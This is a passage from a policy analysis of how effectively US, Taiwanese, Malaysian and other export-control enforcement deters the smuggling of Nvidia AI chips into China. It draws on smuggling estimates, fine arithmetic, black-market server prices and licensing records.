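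A separate set of rules, from January 2021, deals with foreign laws that interfere with Chinese companies' trade with third countries. The Commerce Ministry can forbid compliance with such a law, though a company can ask for an exemption. For example, the ministry could issue an order covering a German supplier that stops selling to a Chinese customer because of the EAR. The supplier would then risk a BIS fine if it resumed sales, or a lawsuit in China if it did not. A lawsuit is the greatest threat to companies with factories or bank accounts in China, because a Chinese court can seize those assets.

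Chinese law also makes evidence harder to collect. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations in China need official approval to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies or courts. A Chinese subsidiary that sends its sales records to BIS without approval could break that law, even if its American parent is trying to cooperate.

China has also acted against TechInsights, the chip analysis company that found the TSMC dies in Huawei's processors. In October 2025 it put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list", which forbids Chinese organisations and individuals to do business with the company or give it information. TechInsights can still examine Huawei products that it buys elsewhere, but it has lost a legal way to obtain them in China.

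China says the United States stretches national security to hold back Chinese industry and applies its own law to other countries' trade. In May 2025, after BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, the Commerce Ministry called the policy bullying and protectionist and said anyone who helped carry it out might break the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Beijing has made a similar complaint about Taiwan. Sputnik quotes a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office as saying in October 2026 that attempts to suppress mainland technology companies were the real source of risk to the chip supply chain.

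China's complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, since no international agreement requires a German or Malaysian company to follow the EAR. But China's own rare-earth controls of October 2025, which it later suspended, also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology. China therefore has a stronger case against the purpose of the US controls than against their application abroad.

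### How the systems compare

| System | What the law forbids | What the authorities or a claimant must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Supplying advanced AI chips to China without a licence | For a crime, a wilful violation; for a civil fine, usually only the violation | Up to 20 years in prison; a civil fine of usually up to twice the value |
| Taiwan, charges in the B300 case | Forgery and breach of trust | False papers, or betrayal of a company's interests | Up to five years in prison for four of the defendants |
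| Taiwan, planned | Sending listed AI servers and chips to China without a permit | That the goods were listed and the exporter had no permit; the plan does not yet specify what the exporter must have known | Up to five years in prison, a fine of NT$3 million, or both |
| Singapore, fraud charge | Deceiving a supplier | A false statement, made dishonestly | Up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both |
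| Malaysia | Exporting or transshipping US-origin AI chips without a permit | The shipment, and possibly that the exporter had reason to suspect misuse | Prison or a fine |
| China | Carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies | That the company acted because of the foreign measure | Damages and official orders |

Taiwan's plan would not raise the maximum sentence for the four defendants who already face five years. It would mainly change what prosecutors have to prove, since they could rely on the export itself and would no longer need a forged document or a deceived company. This matters most when the supplier's own staff took part, because a defendant can argue that the supplier was not deceived if its managers knew the real destination. Prosecutors then have to show that those managers were acting against their employer.

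Prosecution can be much simpler when the conduct breaks local export law. In July 2025, for example, a Rotterdam court sentenced a former employee of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to a contact in Russia. European Union sanctions prohibited this, so prosecutors did not have to rely on US law. The Netherlands also requires licences for exports of advanced lithography machines, which gives it a basis for similar cases involving China.

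## Whether enforcement deters violations

Arresting a smuggler stops that smuggler's shipments. Enforcement has a wider effect only if it also discourages people whom the authorities never catch. The argument that it does so depends on four premises:

1. People who might break the rules weigh what they would gain against the penalty they expect.
2. They think the authorities are likely enough to catch them.
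3. The penalty is large enough, given that chance.
4. A buyer who loses a supplier cannot easily get the same computing power another way.

Without the last premise, every seller that BIS can punish might obey the law while Chinese companies still found the computing power elsewhere.

### Whether violators weigh the risk

Some violators considered the risk of being caught. Cadence's staff would have had little reason to hide a customer's name unless they feared discovery. If the charges in the Super Micro case are true, the conspirators responded to inspections by setting up replica servers, so they took detection seriously but believed they could avoid it. GlobalFoundries and Bosch did not consider the risk, because neither realised it was breaking the law.

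Even people who weigh the likely fine against the profit from a violation may not be the ones who pay the fine. A sales manager can earn a bonus this year on an illegal order, and the company's shareholders can bear the fine five years later.

### The arithmetic of a fine

Suppose a company's profit is a share m of its illegal sales, and BIS fines it k times those sales if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, the company gains m on each dollar of sales and expects to lose p × k. A fine therefore deters a calculating company only if:

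p × k > m, or p > m ÷ k

Bosch made about $11.4 million on sales of $72.4 million, so m was about 16%. For a company with that margin, the necessary chance of detection depends on the fine:

| Fine | When it could apply | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sales | Bosch's fine, after it disclosed the violations | 32% |
| Equal to the sales | Upper limit of the base penalty for an undisclosed violation that is not egregious | 16% |
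| Twice the sales | The usual legal maximum | 8% |
| Four times the sales | The maximum under the bills in Congress | 4% |

A company that breaks the law on purpose is unlikely to report itself, and BIS would probably treat its conduct as egregious. The 8% figure is therefore more relevant to deliberate violations than the 32% figure, if the company expects the maximum penalty. It may expect less, because Seagate paid only 27% of its sales. At that rate, a company with Bosch's margin would need to face a 58% chance of detection to be deterred.

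Delay weakens a fine further. If a company can earn 8% a year on its profit and pays the fine four years later, the 32% threshold rises to 43%. But a company that faces a 10% risk of detection each year has a 34% chance of being caught within four years, and BIS can then fine it for every sale within the five-year time limit.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

A manager who is sent to prison cannot pass that penalty on to shareholders. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), on the investigation that caught Hao Global, notes that prosecutors treat wilful violations as serious national security crimes with "significant prison exposure". Criminal fines also affect whether a violation is worth the risk. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination* (2026), they could have cost Bosch well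 over $100 million, or about 1.4 times its sales to Huawei, but only if prosecutors had proved that it acted wilfully.

Companies that depend on American goods may fear a denial order more than any fine. A well-known company may also lose customers and bank credit after a public case. These threats do little to deter a front company that exists only to place a few orders.

Fines can reduce mistakes only if companies respond by spending more on prevention. Suppose that better training and screening cost $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $36 million fine by 10 percentage points. The expected saving is $3.6 million a year, so the spending is worthwhile. But a company has to suspect that it has a problem before it will spend the money, and Bosch's staff were confident that they did not have one.

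### Who pays the large fines

Carlson (2025) argues in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* that export control penalties used to be "peanuts" compared with those for foreign bribery but are now becoming very large. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon in May 2026 said big companies "are not going to pay much attention to small penalties".

Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. Applied Materials and Cadence appear to account for more than 90% of this, and neither was smuggling AI chips. Both had large American businesses that the government could collect from. A trading company in Malaysia can close before BIS finishes its investigation, so the fine it expects to pay may be close to zero whatever the legal maximum. Higher maximum fines would do little to deter such companies, whereas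 arrests and seizures could do more.

### How many AI chips smugglers moved

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling the authorities detect, but researchers have estimated the total amount smuggled. Some give their estimates in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power in which one Nvidia H100 counts as one and a faster chip counts as more.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
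| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS, a Washington research institute, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a middle estimate of 10% (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk built on that work to project a figure for 2025.

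The newest full estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), uses two methods. The supply-side method starts with court cases and press investigations that together allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, giving a middle estimate of 530,000.

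The resale-side estimate starts with the number of dealers in China multiplied by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It is based on an assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer, the middle estimate was 700,000 chips. Combining the two sides gave 660,000 chips, about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

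Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description globally, since smuggled chips provide 3% of the world's computing power, but it understates their importance in China, where they provide a third.

### What the estimates show about detection

The supply-side estimate assumes a detection rate, so it cannot show how likely detection is. Epoch AI used a middle value of 25% for the share of smuggling that becomes known, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each known smuggled chip would represent ten in total if the true share were 10%, but only 1.25 if it were 80%.

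The resale estimate provides a rough check. If smugglers sold 700,000 H100-equivalents and the known cases cover 300,000, about 43% came to light. The resale estimate ranges from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so the share could be as low as 13% or close to 100%. Even 13% is above the 8% needed to deter a company with Bosch's margin that expects the maximum fine. But these figures count cases known only from newspaper reports or unproven charges, and many of those may never lead to a penalty.

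Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the known total. The Megaspeed figure comes from an Nvidia audit in late 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the known total falls from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. Grunewald also cites a report by The Information, based on two people's accounts, that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China. Some of these chips may already be included in the known total.

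Public records show that smuggling happens but capture little of it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips identified by name in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

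Trade statistics suggest a much larger flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, the $3.2 billion difference would represent 64,000 chips. Some of the difference may be innocent, since two countries can classify a product differently or disagree about where a shipment came from.

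### Comparing the estimates with prosecutions

By mid-November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations. That is a small number compared with the estimated hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, but a single case can cover a large share of the trade. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro allegations involve about 141,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of its middle estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

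American prosecutors can deter the people who obtain servers abroad, particularly those who live in the United States or travel to countries that might extradite them. They have much less influence over dealers in China. According to Epoch AI, selling restricted chips is not illegal within China, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 active distributors there in 2024.

Smuggling grew while prosecutions increased. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Most of that growth came from faster chips, as the estimated number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The increase does not prove that enforcement failed, because new restrictions in 2025 also gave buyers more reason to smuggle, and smuggling might have grown faster without the prosecutions. The Super Micro charges came in March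 2026, too late to affect these figures.

### What prices in China show

Street prices are the best public evidence for 2026. They concern servers with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips:

| Date | Price of a B300 server in China |
|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | 4 million yuan, about $0.55 million |
| April 2026 | Nearly $1 million |
| June 2026 | More than $1.1 million |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million |
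| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million |
| 3 December 2026 | $3 million |

The earliest price comes from dealers who spoke to the Financial Times, as reported in TechNews's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). ifeng's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) gives the April and June prices and attributes the rise to the American crackdown on indirect imports. The later figures come from Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026), and 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026).

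Server prices may rise because enforcement reduces the number of servers getting through or leads smugglers to charge more for the risk, but they may also rise because demand has grown. Rental prices help separate these explanations. 方 reports that the cost of renting a B300 in China rose by nearly 10% in the weeks after mid-November, while in the United States it fell by 7% from its October level, to $7.19 an hour. A worldwide shortage would probably have raised both. The November rule on remote access probably contributed to the rise in Chinese rents, but it cannot explain most of the rise in server prices, because a week before BIS issued the rule, a server already cost $2.8 million.

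*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled by June to as much as $82,000, and that some buyers were adapting gaming chips for AI work. Buyers would be unlikely to accept old or adapted chips if they could easily get newer ones. American enforcement is not the only possible cause of the shortage, as the article also mentions a customs freeze.

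Higher prices also increase the reward for smuggling. In June a smuggler who bought a server for $400,000 and sold it for $1.1 million made a gross profit of 64% of the sale price. In late November, when Ferreira put Chinese prices at five to six times American ones, the gross profit was at least 80%. Even with a fine of twice the sale price, the chance of detection needed to deter a smuggler would have risen from 32% to at least 40%. If BIS based the fine on the American purchase price instead, the profit would be four to five times that price and the maximum fine only twice it, so a civil fine could not deter even a smuggler who was certain to be caught. In practice several middlemen share the profit and pay for transport and false papers, but the calculation shows why prison and forfeiture matter more than fines in this trade.

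### Other changes in behaviour

Some lawful companies have become more cautious. TSMC and Samsung held back Chinese orders after the November rule, and Downing reports that Nvidia had already required partners that rent out its chips abroad to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that on 13 November, before BIS issued the rule, banking executives said about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. The banks' caution may have prevented some diversion, but it also affected data centres that had nothing to do with smuggling.

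Other sellers seem undeterred. Ferreira writes that finding restricted Nvidia chips in Shenzhen is "simply a matter of asking the right person". A week later, 方 reported that resellers there had run out of B300 servers and were offering older chips instead. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published on 24 November, identified several Chinese companies that claimed to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong, and at least one said it got them from Malaysia. Sellers may not have the chips they advertise, but advertising them suggests little fear of American prosecutors.

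### Whether buyers can find another route

Chinese companies have used several substitutes for smuggled servers. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and trained models there on rented Nvidia servers. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. On that estimate, acting only against smuggling would have left Chinese companies a large supply of rented chips abroad until November 2026.

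The new rule narrows that route, but companies can also rent smuggled servers inside China. According to financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a company that distributes drones. The distributor bought them from a firm owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a developer can use smuggled chips without dealing with a smuggler.

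Recent prices suggest that the substitutes are imperfect, since few buyers would pay $3 million for a server if they could rent as much computing power as they wanted. The last premise is therefore partly true, and probably more so since the November rule. It is weakest for companies that can manage with older or Chinese chips.

### Licences for 879,000 chips

Critics say the US government weakens enforcement when it treats controls as something to trade. Examples include its suspension of the Affiliates Rule after talks with China and its approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. In December 2025 President Trump approved H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% charge on sellers, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* (2026). In January 2026 BIS replaced an effective presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Applicants had to show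 that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer had screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States.

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the law normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications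 relied on possible smuggling fronts.

An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the approvals cover more computing power than Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped" and that Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, fewer than 5% of the number approved.

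Bargaining could still weaken deterrence. Sellers may expect the government to soon permit sales that it now punishes. 方 reports that Trump has said the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, within two or three years. The 25% charge also gives the government a financial interest in sales that it restricts for security reasons. Jurors may wonder why smuggling an H200 is a serious crime when BIS licenses the same chip for Tencent, even though exports still require a licence.

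There is little evidence of a direct link between trade talks and particular cases. According to Kharon, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Trump's May 2026 summit with China's president ended without new discussions of chip controls. BIS announced the Bosch penalty a month later and issued the remote-access rule in November. The government has bargained over the rules, but no public record shows that it dropped a smuggling case as part of a deal.

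### Whether legal sales reduce smuggling

Supporters of licensed sales reply that a company which can buy chips legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. Some evidence from 2025 supports this. That April, the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers then brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July. When the US government lifted the restriction that month, demand on the grey market seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether the grey market recovered.

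The episode is a weak test, because smugglers' customers most wanted the much faster B200. A buyer who wants a B200 may not accept an H20, and may not accept a licensed H200 in place of a B300. B300 prices rose throughout 2026 despite the H200 licences, but that does not refute the argument either, since so few licensed chips arrived. A better test would be whether smuggling fell after hundreds of thousands of H200s had reached their buyers.

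### China's own chip industry

Another objection is that successful enforcement helps China's chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Chinese makers held 41% of the country's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. More recently, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited by 方. Those orders give Huawei and its rivals money for research and customers who will find faults in their products.

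American controls did not cause all of that shift. China was already supporting its chip industry, and its own restrictions on Nvidia imports push buyers towards domestic suppliers. A larger market share does not show that Chinese chips have caught up, since a company might buy a slower chip just because it cannot get a faster one. Chinese manufacturers still have to produce enough working dies and find high-bandwidth memory, and controls on chipmaking equipment make both harder.

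Smuggling and renting let Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, so more effective enforcement increases demand for Chinese alternatives. Whether enforcement still benefits the United States on balance depends mainly on how quickly China's manufacturers can improve and how valuable an advantage in computing power is in the meantime.
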